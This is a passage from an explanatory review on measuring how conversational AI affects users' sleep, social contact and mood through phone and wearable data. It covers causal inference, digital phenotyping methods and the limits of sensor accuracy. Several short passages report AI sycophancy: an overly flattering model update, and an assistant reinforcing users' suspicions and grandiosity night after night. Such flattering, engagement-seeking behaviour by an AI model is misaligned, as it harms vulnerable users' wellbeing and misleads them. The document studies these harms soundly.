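# Using changes in users' sleep, social contact and mood as evidence of how AI systems affect them

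## What it would mean for a change in behaviour to be evidence of AI influence

Around a quarter of surveyed US adults and over half of surveyed UK adults report using AI every day, according to figures in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people change over repeated sessions with a language model. Developers judge conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude mainly by what they write. But heavy users sometimes sleep less, see fewer people or feel worse, and those changes happen outside the chat. Phones and wearables can record some of them, which researchers call digital phenotyping. A developer could in principle use these records as an evaluation signal, a measurement for judging whether a deployed AI system, or a new version of it, is doing good or harm. Whether that would work depends on how much a change in someone's life reveals about its cause.

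Suppose that in September a user named Joan talks to an assistant for twenty minutes after dinner. By November her sessions run past midnight, she sleeps six hours instead of seven and a half, and she has stopped making weekend plans. The assistant could have caused these changes, but so could other things. Joan may have developed insomnia and started using the assistant at night because she was already awake. Or her partner may have left in October, and she may have slept badly, lost touch with friends who were mostly the partner's, and had much more to talk about. Her phone would record much the same thing in each case, but the right response depends on the cause. If the insomnia came first, taking the assistant away would leave Joan just as awake and with less company.

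HealthKnowledge's *Association and Causation*, a public health textbook, lists chance and bias among the other things that can produce an association. Joan may have had a bad November by chance, or she may have bought a new watch that counts sleep differently.

### Three inferences from the phone to the chatbot

Any verdict on the chatbot from Joan's phone data needs three inferences:

- from device data to behaviour (the screen went dark at 1:40, so Joan was asleep by 1:40);
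- from behaviour to her state (she stayed in for three weekends, so she is withdrawing from people);
- from a change to its cause (she is withdrawing because of the AI and not because of something else).

Research on phone sensing describes how to infer Joan's state from her phone's data. *Personal Sensing* (Mohr, Zhang and Schueller, 2017) divides this inference into layers. Raw sensor readings, which mean little on their own, become features, such as an estimated bedtime or a count of outgoing calls. Features combine into behavioural markers, such as disturbed sleep, and markers combine into an estimate of a clinical state, such as depression. *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) organises its review of suicide research around the same layers. The last layer is the person's condition, but a developer also needs a layer for what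 caused it.

Sleep is relatively easy to measure with devices. Mohr and colleagues report that several groups have estimated its duration from phone sensors with about 90% accuracy, and for heavy phone users such as students, the times when the screen locks and unlocks are enough. But chatting with an assistant can make these estimates wrong. If Joan moves to her laptop at midnight, or talks to the assistant by voice in the dark, her phone data will look as if she is asleep. This is worse than ordinary error because it grows with the use of the assistant, which is the behaviour being studied.

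Inferring a person's state from their behaviour is harder. Someone who stays in could be withdrawn or on a tight budget. Mohr and colleagues point out that few phone calls do not imply weak ties, because people seldom ring some of those closest to them. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about suicide risk, where a drop in social contact can signal a crisis in one person and be routine for another. One study in their review used time at home, distance travelled and variety of location as markers of social connectedness, withdrawal and loss of pleasure, which is a lot to infer from one GPS trace. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression*, a review of smartphone studies, found sleep to be a strong predictor, but some people slept more under stress and others less. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, makes the general point that behavioural signals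 of this sort are not inherently psychiatric. Mood is even harder to infer from sensor data, so researchers usually have to ask people about it.

A person can also be in a bad state without having been harmed. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines well-being by how a person's life goes over the longer run, and notes that discomfort can contribute to it, as when an athlete trains hard. If the assistant helped Joan see that her relationship was over, a month of low mood and empty weekends might be part of her life going better.

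Methodologists divide these problems into construct validity and internal validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure, and it covers the inferences up to and including Joan's state. Internal validity, in the definition that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts, concerns whether a difference comes from access to a specific AI system. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. A sleep laboratory could measure Joan's nights perfectly without showing why they got shorter, and an otherwise flawless randomised trial with a poor measure of withdrawal would show that AI had changed something without showing what. Surveys, experiments, clinical cases and company records each support some of the three inferences better than others, and a finding from any of them is only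 as reliable as the weakest inference it depends on.

### Confounding, reverse causation and the size of an effect

Joan's breakup is a confounder, a third factor that changes both AI use and the outcome and so makes them move together. Her insomnia illustrates reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome actually drives the exposure (MR Dictionary, *reverse causality*). With chatbots, the obvious worry is that loneliness drives use, since lonely people have a good reason to start talking to one.

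Causation can also run both ways at once. Researchers dispute whether poor sleep leads to trouble regulating emotions or the reverse, according to *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*, an overview of earlier reviews. Joan could be in a loop where a bad night leads to a long chat, which leads to a worse night. Whether the AI caused her poor sleep would then have no yes-or-no answer, and it would be more useful to ask how much less she sleeps than she would without the AI.

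Nobody can observe that directly, because Joan lives through November only once, so researchers compare groups. Comparing users with non-users is not enough. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that observational studies cannot separate AI's effects from existing differences in people's social lives. If a coin toss decides who keeps the chatbot, breakups and insomnia are about equally common in both groups, and any difference beyond chance comes from the chatbot.

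Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people typically vary, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. If sleep has an SD of one hour, losing six minutes a night is an effect of 0.1 SD. Zhao and colleagues found a fall in loneliness of about that size when ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks. No one could spot a shift of 0.1 SD in Joan's record, because her sleep varies far more than that from night to night. Across hundreds of millions of users, it could still add up to a lot of lost sleep.

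### Effects of use and effects of model behaviour

Giving up AI reveals an effect of use, which is the difference between a person's life with AI and the same life without it. An effect of model behaviour is the difference made by the AI behaving one way rather than another. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured this second kind of effect in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of a single model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned about 2,000 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone had the same schedule, so the greater sadness people reported at the end of conversations with the warmer versions came from how the model behaved, not from how long they had talked to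 it.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give this a formal shape. Let Y be an outcome, such as hours of sleep, and let π be a policy, meaning whatever governs how the system replies: its training, its standing instructions and so on. The effect of deploying one system rather than another is then

E[Y(π) − Y(π′)]

which is the average difference between the sleep people would get under version π and the sleep they would get under version π′. For an effect of use, put "no AI at all" in place of π′.

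A developer choosing between two versions needs to compare π with π′. If giving up either version would add ten minutes to the average user's sleep, that is worth knowing, but it doesn't help the developer decide which to release. Both versions could also be better for people than no AI, while the new one is worse than the old. A study that only compared using AI with not using it would miss that difference.

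Developers have made such choices on other grounds. In May 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explained why it had released an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of people who tried the model in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, seemed to like it. The Decoder, a technology news site summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at the company. Joan, who comes back every night past midnight, would count as a success by those measures.

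The developer must also decide whether to let the amount of use vary. Say the new version is better company, and people talk to it for fifty minutes a night instead of thirty. A trial with a fixed schedule would leave out the extra twenty minutes, which may cause most of the harm. So for a release decision it makes sense to let use vary, and to fix it only when the developer wants to know whether the new version's tone does harm even when people use it for the same amount of time. Comparing heavy with light users of the new version will not work, because insomnia like Joan's could be the cause of heavy use rather than its result.

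The content of the conversations raises the same difficulty. Fresh and Shin imagine a study that randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll escalates, so their conversations differ because of how each of them behaves. A randomised trial can show that one version of a chatbot is worse for people than another, but showing which sort of conversation was responsible takes further assumptions.

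### Judging a system and flagging a person

A developer could use outward signals to judge a system from averages over many users, which is very different from using them to flag an individual user, such as Joan, as someone in trouble.

If a phone's estimate of each person's sleep is typically off by an hour, at random and in either direction, averaging over 100,000 users shrinks the error to about eleven seconds. Averaging does not remove errors that mostly go in one direction, such as those caused by voice chats in the dark, if one version of the AI system encourages more of these chats. It can also hide real effects. Stress lengthens some people's sleep and shortens others', so a version that distresses its users could leave mean sleep unchanged. The harm may also fall on only a few users. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint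 of a New York Times report, OpenAI's tweaks to make the chatbot appeal to more people made it riskier for some of them. A developer would therefore have to look at the extremes as well as the mean.

Errors cannot average out when the data come from a single person, and predictions are even less reliable when the outcome is rare. Suppose one user in a thousand is in serious trouble in a given week, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 900 people who need help and 49,950 who do not, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is correct. This assumes a better detector than those in the suicide-risk studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, which scored between 0.56 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hypothetical detector would score above 0.9. Another review, *Digital and Immersive Technologies for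 Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, concludes that digital phenotyping is not yet a validated early-warning system for relapse in psychosis.

Measuring averages and flagging individuals also raise different objections. A developer can compute averages from volunteers' pooled data, so the objections are mostly about consent and about a company holding such data at all. To flag Joan, someone has to identify her and then write to her or alert someone else, based on a guess that is usually wrong.

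### Why tests before release miss these outcomes

Most testing before release consists of sending a model difficult prompts and grading its replies, so it involves no users whose sleep, social contact or mood could change. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting risk factors in conversations, describes gaps both before and after release: testing beforehand is finite and cannot anticipate everything that real users will bring out, while studies of bad outcomes arrive only after the harm has accumulated.

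Much of the difficulty is that a change in a user may only become clear over time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, imagine a user who raises signs of mental health difficulty ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions the same words may indicate something more serious, even though the amount of text is similar. They propose treating the model as an intervention on people and measuring its effects with the tools of the behavioural sciences. Anderson and colleagues likewise argue that evaluating single sessions misses some of the harm that many small nudges do together, and add that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did.

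One way around this is to have a language model play the user over many sessions. Mitchell and colleagues see uses for such simulations, but warn that they drift into unrealistic stories over long periods and cannot reveal risks absent from the training data. A simulated Joan can also write that she slept badly, but she has no sleep to measure. A developer could instead run a trial with real people before release, as Kirk and colleagues did for research. A four-week trial would show the effects of four weeks' use, but could miss a decline like Joan's, which took two months.

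### How AI use could reach sleep, company and mood

The simplest way AI can change users' behaviour is by taking time from other activities, such as sleep when they use a chatbot late at night. Kirk and colleagues compare this to heavy use of social media and smartphones, which displaces sleep, exercise and socialising. But if AI speeds up people's work, as Zhao and colleagues note, they may spend the saved hours with each other.

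Displaced requests for help are less obvious. Someone who asks an assistant how to fix a spreadsheet does not ask a colleague, and so also misses the small talk around the question. People may also lose contact incidentally when AI takes over a task that would have involved others. This route may matter more than companionship simply because of volume. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance was the largest use, at 28.8%, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. The lost contact would also be hard to detect, because the chat would contain only a harmless-looking spreadsheet question and no log would record the conversation that didn't happen.

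Emotional attachment is a third possibility. Kirk and colleagues start from a distinction in psychology between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. People can keep returning to an experience they enjoy less and less because they still want it. It is unsettled how far people's bonds with AI count as attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. People in those studies formed meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but the studies did not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction. For outward signals such as sleep, whether people stay up late to use an AI matters more than whether their bond with it is called attachment.

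An assistant that agrees with whatever a user proposes can also reinforce a suspicion or a grand theory night after night. Anderson and colleagues cite families who describe weeks of mounting reliance, withdrawal, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes ending in emergency intervention.

These routes should produce different changes in behaviour. If chatting takes time away from sleep, users should sleep less on nights with long chats. If users ask an AI for help instead of colleagues, they should have less contact with colleagues during the day, but their sleep should not change. If an AI reinforces users' beliefs, it might drastically change a few people, which would barely affect an average.

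AI systems could also improve users' sleep, social contact and mood. Kirk and colleagues report that others hope AI companionship will improve mood, reduce loneliness, offer advice without judgement and even reduce suicidal thoughts. A user who can put a worry into words at bedtime may fall asleep sooner, and someone who rehearses a difficult phone call with an assistant may then make the call. Longer sleep and more social contact would count in a system's favour, so an evaluation that looked only for harm would misjudge the system's overall effect. It could also misjudge the effect on Joan, who sleeps six hours when she uses the chatbot but might have slept only four without it.

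## How phones and wearables are used to measure sleep, social contact and mood

A phone has no sleep sensor, but it can record when its screen is on, how it moves, roughly where it is and how much noise surrounds it. Researchers use such readings to estimate hours of sleep, bedtimes, withdrawal and loneliness, and what a change in an estimate can mean depends on how they calculated it.

### Where the method came from

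The term "digital phenotyping" dates from the mid-2010s. A phenotype is an organism's set of observable traits, and in 1982 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that it should include the organism's effects on its surroundings, such as a beaver's dam. *Innovative Digital Cognitive Behavioral Treatment for Insomnia Disorder in Adults (dCBT-i)* traces the digital version of the concept to Jain and colleagues in 2015, while *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* credits the term to Onnela, Torous and colleagues in 2016. Also in 2016, Torous, Onnela and colleagues presented Beiwe, an open platform for collecting raw phone data, in *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry*. They offered it as an alternative to commercial tools that other researchers could not inspect.

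*StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) followed 48 students from a programming class at Dartmouth College for a ten-week term. An app on their phones logged movement, sound, light, location and nearby devices, and asked them about their mood and stress. As deadlines increased, the students slept less, moved less and spent less time around conversation. *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (Saeb, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that people with more depressive symptoms divided their time less evenly among the places they visited. Both studies are old and small, but researchers still use many of the measures they defined.

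Studies remain small. Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, reviewed 65 studies that relied on phone sensors alone. The median study had 52 participants and lasted eight weeks, and depression was the most common subject. Researchers checked the phone data against clinical rating scales in 41 studies, experience sampling (short questions during daily life) in 18, clinicians' diagnoses in nine, and physiological tests, such as overnight recordings in a sleep laboratory, in three. An "accurate" phone measure in this field is therefore usually one that agrees with a questionnaire.

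### From a sensor reading to a symptom score

The clinical state, the last of the layers that Mohr and colleagues describe, is usually measured by a score on a symptom scale. Researchers check whether a behavioural marker, such as short sleep, correlates with that score. The scale is often the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression and gives a total from 0 to 27.

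The table shows how each of five signals is traced from a raw reading to a symptom scale. The last column gives the correlation (r) between the feature and the symptom score. r ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The places row comes from Saeb and colleagues, and the other rows come from end-of-term scores in Wang and colleagues.

| Raw reading | Feature | Behavioural marker | Link to a symptom scale |
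|---|---|---|---|
| Light, sound, movement, phone lock | Hours of estimated sleep | Short sleep | Depression, r = −0.38 |
| Microphone | Conversations nearby in the daytime | Little talk with others | Depression, r = −0.39 |
| Bluetooth | Number of devices nearby | Few people around | Depression, r = −0.36 |
| GPS | Evenness of time across places | Retreat to one or two places | Depression, r = −0.58 |
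| Movement sensor | Time spent moving each day | Inactivity | Loneliness, r = −0.39 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Trouble sleeping is one of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, so some correlation between sleep and the score is built in. Wang and colleagues also compared many features with four questionnaires, at the start and end of term and for different parts of the day, so a few of their correlations probably arose by chance. And a correlation across students shows that those who slept less tended to be more depressed, but not that a student became more depressed after sleeping less.

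### Sleep

The simplest phone method estimates sleep as the longest stretch in which the screen stays off and the phone lies still. If Joan locks her phone at 1:40 a.m. and it does not move until 7:50, the method records six hours and ten minutes of sleep. It does not account for naps or interrupted sleep.

Wang and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence instead: how dark it was, how quiet it was, whether the phone was still and whether it was locked. Each is weak alone, since a dark, quiet room could also contain someone watching a film on a laptop. Their estimate of sleep duration is a weighted sum,

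Sleep = α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + α₃F₃ + α₄F₄

where each F is one of the four features and each α is a weight, never negative, that the researchers fit using people whose sleep they already know. The estimate came within about 32 minutes of the true duration. For bedtimes, they compared the phone with wristbands that ten of the students wore, and 95% of the estimates fell within 25 minutes. Joan's loss of an hour and a half would stand out against errors of that size.

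Other researchers count interruptions to sleep. In one study reviewed by Dumas and colleagues, researchers followed 47 adults with diabetes in India for 20 weeks and treated screen-on events between midnight and 6 am as a sign of disturbed sleep. People with more of these events tended to be more depressed. This measure would work poorly for studying chatbots. If Joan unlocks her phone at 2 am to talk to the assistant, the same event counts as both AI use and disturbed sleep, so both measures will rise together regardless of how the chat affects her sleep.

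Sleep estimates from a wristband or smartwatch depend less on phone use than estimates from a phone do. The device infers sleep mainly from a still wrist and a slower, steadier pulse, so it is unlikely to mistake typing on a laptop for sleep. It could still be wrong when someone lies in bed listening to a voice assistant, and it records nothing while charging.

Wearables also let researchers study when people sleep and how their bodies function during sleep. *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* (Busshart, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of depression that used phones, wearables or computers. In one study of 623 people with phones and Fitbits, sleep timing was correlated with the severity of depression. In another study of 290 people, variations in heart rate and daily rhythm were linked to severity.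 *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Ricci, Sarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartwatch study that followed 38 people for 26 months. Lower heart-rate variability during sleep, which a phone on the bedside table could not have measured, was associated with more severe "positive" symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions.

### Social contact

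Call and message logs are the most direct record of contact a phone keeps. Researchers usually ignore the content and count calls made, received and missed, their length and the number of different people involved. The direction of the calls matters. Dumas and colleagues describe a study of 120 adults in China in which fewer incoming calls and more frequent use of social media were associated with depression. In a study of 24 South Korean adolescents, however, those with depression received more calls than those without. Among people with bipolar disorder, severe depressive symptoms were associated with receiving more calls, making fewer and answering fewer. Perhaps friends call more when someone stops getting in touch. A simple total would hide that pattern, because the extra incoming calls would offset the drop in outgoing ones.

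Phones can also detect nearby conversation. The *StudentLife* app split sound into 15-millisecond slices, computed acoustic features for each slice and used a statistical model to label stretches as speech or not speech. A second step grouped the speech into conversations and counted them. The app kept no recordings and did not identify speakers, so it could only establish that a student was around conversation. Wang and colleagues used location data to remove lectures, which contain a lot of speech but little social contact. Software of this kind might well count an hour spent talking aloud to a voice assistant as an hour of social contact. If so, a user's measured social contact could rise even if the assistant had replaced their friends.

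Bluetooth gives a rougher measure of social contact. The phone scans for other devices within a few metres, and researchers use the count to estimate how many people are nearby, so a crowded bus would count as more contact than dinner with one friend.

Location data takes more processing. Saeb and colleagues recorded GPS position every five minutes and discarded readings taken while the person was moving faster than 1 km/h. They grouped the rest into places with a radius of up to 500 metres, so visiting a neighbour down the street could count as staying at home. They defined "home" as the place where a person was most often between midnight and 6 am, provided it was among that person's three most visited places. This definition worked because none of the participants had night jobs.

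They then measured how evenly people spread their time with entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i, and ln is the natural logarithm. H is zero if a person stays in one place, and rises as a person divides their time more evenly and among more places.

Suppose that in a September week Joan spends 55% of her stationary time at home, 25% at the office, 10% at a friend's flat, 5% at the gym and 5% in a café. Then

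H = 0.33 + 0.35 + 0.23 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.21

In a November week she spends 88% at home, 10% at the office and 2% at the supermarket, which gives

H = 0.11 + 0.23 + 0.08 = 0.42

Entropy has fallen by about two-thirds. Much of the drop comes from her spending two days a week at the office instead of five, and a new policy on working from home would have the same effect.

Saeb and colleagues also used a normalised version, which divides H by its largest possible value for the number of places visited:

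H_norm = H / ln N

With five places in September and three in November, Joan's normalised entropy falls from 0.75 to 0.38. This version ignores how many places there are, so someone who splits the week equally between home and a sick parent's house scores the maximum of 1, well above Joan's score in September, when she was sociable. Neither version identifies which place is home, so 88% of the week at a new partner's flat would look the same as 88% at home. Researchers therefore also report the share of time spent at home.

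Normalised entropy had a correlation of −0.58 with PHQ-9 scores. Many of the 40 recruits had too little usable data, so this figure came from only 18 people, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between roughly −0.16 and −0.82. Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016) repeated the analysis on 48 students over ten weeks in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*. Location measures again correlated with depressive symptoms, but less strongly, at between −0.43 and −0.46. Correlations of that size are useful for research on groups, but they mean that movement accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in symptoms between people.

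### Predicting loneliness from a student's phone

All of these signals measure social contact, and people who have a lot of contact can still be lonely. In *StudentLife*, Wang and colleagues found that students who were around less conversation tended to be more depressed, but found no link between conversation and loneliness.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict loneliness itself from phone data. They collected seven streams from students over a 17-week semester: app use, battery, calls, keyboard, location, messages and screen. In weeks 7 and 17, the students filled in an eight-item short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored from 8 to 32. Of 151 participants, 88 had enough data. For each questionnaire, the researchers computed 76 features a day over the preceding two weeks, or 1,064 per student. They trained a random forest, which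 averages the predictions of many decision trees, and repeatedly removed the least useful feature until the error stopped falling.

The best models' predictions were off by an average of 3.29 points at midterm and 3.98 at the end. Whether that is good depends on how much the scores varied. If their SD was about 5 points, guessing the average for every student would be off by about 4. Wu and colleagues do not give that comparison. Some of the selected features are also hard to explain, such as the shortest time the phone stayed unlocked on day 13. With twelve times as many features as students, a search is bound to find some that fit by chance.

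Screen use contributed most to both models, followed by location, while calls and messages dropped out of both. The signals that most resemble social contact were thus the least helpful for predicting whether students felt they lacked it. This complicates evaluations of AI, because time with a chatbot is usually screen time. A model that associates long screen sessions with loneliness could rate a user as lonelier simply because she chats more, even if the chats help.

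Wu and colleagues also gave the data to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, one stream at a time. Without an example from the same student, its predictions were off by 7.4 to 11.1 points and tended to overestimate loneliness. When the prompt included the student's own midterm data and answers, the error fell to 5.2–7.2 points. Part of that improvement may have come from the earlier answers alone, since loneliness may not change much in ten weeks.

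### Mood

Researchers still usually measure mood by asking people how they feel. In *StudentLife*, students saw a grid of 16 photographs on their phones and tapped the one closest to how they felt. Each photograph has a score from 1 to 16, and the scores correlate at 0.71 with a standard questionnaire on positive feelings. The app scheduled about eight questions of various kinds a day, and the students sent 35,295 responses over the term.

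People tire of answering repeated questions. Wang and colleagues report that students answered around 70% of them, disliked the longer ones and ignored repetitive ones as the novelty wore off. The missing answers may not be random. Busshart and colleagues reviewed a study of 614 people in which those who engaged less with the monitoring were more depressed. If someone stops answering on their worst days, their average mood will appear to improve.

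Passive data, which a device collects without the person doing anything, would avoid the problem of unanswered questions. Researchers have tried to read mood from typing, voice and face:

- **Typing.** In a laboratory study that Dumas and colleagues describe, 11 adults wrote about a stressful and a relaxing memory on a pressure-sensitive phone keyboard. Differences in how hard they pressed went with differences in the stress they reported. But in a study of 934 people in Busshart and colleagues' review, the timing of keystrokes was only weakly related to depressive symptoms.
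- **Voice.** Software can measure monotony, creakiness and small irregularities in pitch. Dumas and colleagues include a study that analysed the phone calls of 1,814 adults in Japan over two years for signs of depression. In another study, models based on voice could not predict suicidal thoughts without further context.
- **Face.** Busshart and colleagues found a video study of 18 people in which facial and speech features were correlated with a clinician's rating of depression.

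Researchers using these measures still need to ask people questions. The same review includes a study of 20 people in which self-reports predicted clinicians' ratings of depression better than passive sensors did.

The largest recent attempt to use faces is Google's *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 405,448 eight-second clips that front-facing cameras took of 233 US adults over a week of ordinary phone use. The phones could record only in the first ten minutes after an unlock and only while a face was in view. Participants could delete any clip before uploading, and the median participant approved 84% of their clips. A neural network estimated the probability that the person was smiling in each frame. The researchers averaged the logarithm of this probability over each clip and compared each person's clips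 with that person's own average.

Smiling was lowest on Monday and peaked on Sunday. The weekly pattern had a correlation of 0.92 with happiness in a US national poll, and the daily pattern had a correlation of 0.80 with earlier research in which people reconstructed their days from memory. People also smiled slightly more on days when they walked more or got more light. The researchers found no significant relationship between smiling and sleep, screen time or how often people unlocked their phones.

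The correlation of 0.92 is between seven daily averages from one group of people and seven from another. Anything that rises at the weekend, such as restaurant visits, would also produce a high correlation. The analysis did not compare participants' smiles with their own reports of their mood, so it does not show whether someone who smiles less on a Tuesday feels worse that day.

The camera also records people only while they are looking at their phones, and the study had no data on what was on the screen. If Joan smiles at the assistant's jokes at 1 am but is miserable at breakfast, when she isn't looking at her phone, the clips will mostly show her smiling. Participants knew they were contributing to general research but not that anyone would study their smiles. This gave them no reason to perform, which is a strength of the study, but it also makes the method ethically uncomfortable.

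### Comparing people with themselves

Six hours of sleep is a bad night for Joan and a normal one for somebody else. Many researchers therefore compare people with their own past. The simplest version counts how many of a person's own SDs a value lies from that person's own average:

z = (today's value − personal average) / personal SD

If Joan averages 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a standard deviation of 45 minutes, a six-hour night has a z-score of −2. For someone who averages six hours, the same night has a z-score of 0.

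Unusual days are harder to detect with dozens of features, because such a day may be an odd combination of ordinary values. *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem using phone data from 60 people with schizophrenia and related disorders, who took part for up to a year. Eighteen of them relapsed at least once. The researchers computed hourly features such as calls, texts, nearby conversations, movement, screen use and sleep. They then trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct the data from hours in healthy periods. The network makes larger errors on hours that differ from those it was trained on, so the size of the error indicates how unusual an hour is. The researchers averaged these errors over each day and marked the day as an anomaly if the average exceeded a threshold set for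 that patient.

In the median patient who relapsed, the system flagged 25% of days in the month before a relapse and 12% of other days. This is the basis for the study's headline result of 108% more anomalies near relapse, but it also leaves three-quarters of the days before a relapse unflagged. Only 726 of the 20,137 days of data, or 3.6%, fell in the month before a relapse, so if the median rates held throughout, about one flag in fourteen would fall in that month. Results also varied widely between patients. For the worst-performing quarter, the system flagged at least 86% of days that were not near a relapse. The researchers set each patient's threshold using some of the days before that patient's own relapses, so the method as tested could not be applied to someone who has not yet relapsed.

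An anomaly reveals little about what has happened. For two of the patients who relapsed repeatedly, the system correctly detected a change, but the individual features were misleading about what had changed. Before one man's relapses, his phone data suggested that he was sleeping longer, but notes from two of the relapses described trouble sleeping and, in one case, hardly sleeping at all. Before one woman's relapses, her phone detected more conversations, but during one relapse her clinicians noted that she had mostly stopped speaking. Perhaps the man was using his phone less, which looked like sleep, and the woman's phone was picking up more talking by people around her.

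*Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of patients at three sites in the United States and India, found a similar increase, with anomalies 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse. According to *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a review, that study had 76 patients and used a much stricter threshold. Only 13 of its 188 anomalies were associated with a relapse, and its sensitivity was 0.6%, compared with 25% for Adler and colleagues. *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021) reported a sensitivity of 89% using behaviour and symptom reports together. Because these sensitivities differ so widely, the doubling of anomalies is better evidence that behaviour changes before a relapse than that a phone can predict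 one.

The newest systems use language models to make the comparison. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short questionnaire on depression and anxiety and a window of sensor data from the same period, then takes a second window of sensor data at least 50 days later. Four language-model agents each compare the two windows for one kind of behaviour: sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. Another agent combines their accounts, and a last one predicts whether the person's symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened. The system needs no training on other people's data, and it did as well as or better than the best conventional models that had such training. It also gives written reasons for each prediction, though these can be plausible and still wrong.

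This approach always needs a baseline from before the change. Ricci and colleagues point out that people's normal patterns differ so much that a system may have to observe someone for a long time before it can recognise a departure from them. Timing is a particular problem when studying AI use. If recording begins on the day a user first opens the assistant, there is no earlier data for comparison, and if she opened it because her partner had just left, her first few weeks of data will reflect the breakup.

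## How far these measurements can be trusted

Comparing Joan with her own past works only if her phone measures the same thing in November as it did in September. Sleep is the easiest signal to check because researchers can record the same night with several instruments and compare the results.

### How well devices measure sleep

The reference standard for measuring sleep is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain activity, heartbeat and breathing, usually in a laboratory. *Comparison of Sleep Features Across Smartphone Sensors, Actigraphy, and Diaries* (Kirshenbaum, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of four phone apps against polysomnography. The apps' estimates of time in bed correlated with the laboratory's, but their estimates of sleep stages and of the share of that time spent asleep differed significantly.

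Sleeping in a laboratory is burdensome and unlike sleeping at home, so researchers often check phone measurements of sleep against a wrist device instead, but wrist devices also make errors. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (2025), 62 adults spent a night in a sleep laboratory wearing two to four consumer devices, such as a Fitbit or an Apple Watch. Every model recognised more than 90% of the time people were asleep, but only 29% to 52% of the time they were awake.

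A watch that often records wakefulness as sleep makes lost sleep look smaller than it is. Suppose Joan's watch recognises 95% of her sleep and 40% of her wakefulness, and she always spends eight hours in bed. In September she lies awake for half an hour, and the watch reports about 7 hours 25 minutes of sleep. In November she lies awake for two hours, and it reports 6 hours 54 minutes. The watch shows only about a third of the hour and a half of sleep she has lost.

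A wrist device may record time spent chatting with an AI system in bed as sleep. *Capturing sleep–wake cycles by using day-to-day smartphone touchscreen interactions* (2019) compared screen taps with data from a wrist device and found that people regularly touched their phones during what the device recorded as sleep, mostly in the first two and last two hours.

Phone and wrist-device estimates of time in bed can be fairly close on average but far apart on particular nights. Kirshenbaum and colleagues followed 29 students for a week. The phone estimates averaged 42 minutes less than the students' diaries and, for the 13 students who also wore a wrist device, 24 minutes more than the device's estimates. Both differences had a standard deviation of more than two hours.

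*Agreement between smartphone-based mobile sensing and actigraphy sleep metrics* (Lopaczynski, Merranko and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement in 23 young people with bipolar disorder, with errors under 21 minutes for bedtime, waking time and sleep duration. These errors are hard to reconcile with the paper's own averages, in which waking time was 65 minutes earlier by phone than by wrist device. The reported errors are root mean squared errors, which cannot be smaller than the average gap, so they cannot describe the raw disagreement between the two devices. Phones also missed much of the time people spent awake during the night, with an error of 49 minutes, because people who wake at night do not always pick up their phones.

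The most worrying results for using sleep to evaluate AI systems come from Finland. *Multimodal Sleep Measurement and Alignment Analysis in Outpatients With Major Depressive Episode* (Mahir, Luong and colleagues, 2025) measured the sleep of 119 patients and 50 healthy people over two weeks using four methods: a wrist device, a sensor under the mattress, the longest stretch for which the phone stayed locked, and a question each morning. The table shows the average for each method.

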